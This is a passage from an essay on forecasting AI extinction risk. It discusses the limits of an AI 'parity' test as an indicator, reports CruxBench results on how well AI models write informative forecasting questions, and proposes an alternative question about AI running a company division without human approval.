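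Waiting will only partly settle the matter, because only one of the two outcomes will happen. If a machine passes, nobody will find out whether the forecasts for a world without parity were any good. The follow-up survey that McCaslin and colleagues suggest would be a useful test of how well people predict their own changes of mind, but people could predict those changes perfectly and still be wrong about extinction.

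We should therefore trust the direction of the answers more than their size. It is quite believable that a yes would make worried experts more worried and that most of the superforecasters would barely change their forecasts. Nobody knows whether the right multiplier for the experts is 1.2, 1.4 or 2.

### Finding better questions

If parity is a poor indicator, we might look for a better one. The institute found one for the superforecasters, but only through expensive interviews. CruxBench, the test in which Dai and colleagues score AI models' questions by how far betting prices move when the answers arrive, suggests that finding one cheaply is difficult.

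Only three of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, wrote questions that did significantly better than moments chosen at random. Someone who knew the whole price history and picked the most informative hour for each bet would have scored 0.129 bits, compared with 0.016 for the best model. No forecaster could get near 0.129, because some of the biggest price moves followed events that nobody saw coming, but the gap is still wide. Newer models may have narrowed it, since the eight models' scores correlated closely with their general ability (0.90) and AI companies have since released considerably stronger models.

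Dai and colleagues also tested whether the questions were useful by giving three other models the answer to one of them and asking the models to forecast the main outcome. With Claude Opus 4.6's questions, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's questions had moved prices almost as much but helped the forecasters far less. Many of its high-scoring questions were about announcements and statements of intent, while the more useful questions were about actions or firm commitments.

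The same could happen with parity. A well-publicised pass might move many people's estimates of extinction risk without making them more accurate, because opinion on the subject is partly social. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important news. That is sensible if there is news, but the change would spread through the group even if those colleagues had merely been impressed by an exam.

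Small changes of wording might help more than a new subject would. Among pairs of very similar questions in CruxBench that both set a numerical threshold, 84% set different thresholds, and 24% got opposite answers. A version of the parity question could keep the date but drop the exam, and ask, for instance, whether by 2040 any large company will have let an AI run a major division for a year without a person approving its decisions. The answer would be evidence about AI's power as well as its capability, and would not depend on anyone volunteering to organise a test. Nobody has put this question to the sceptics, but they might still leave their forecasts unchanged, since it describes no harm.
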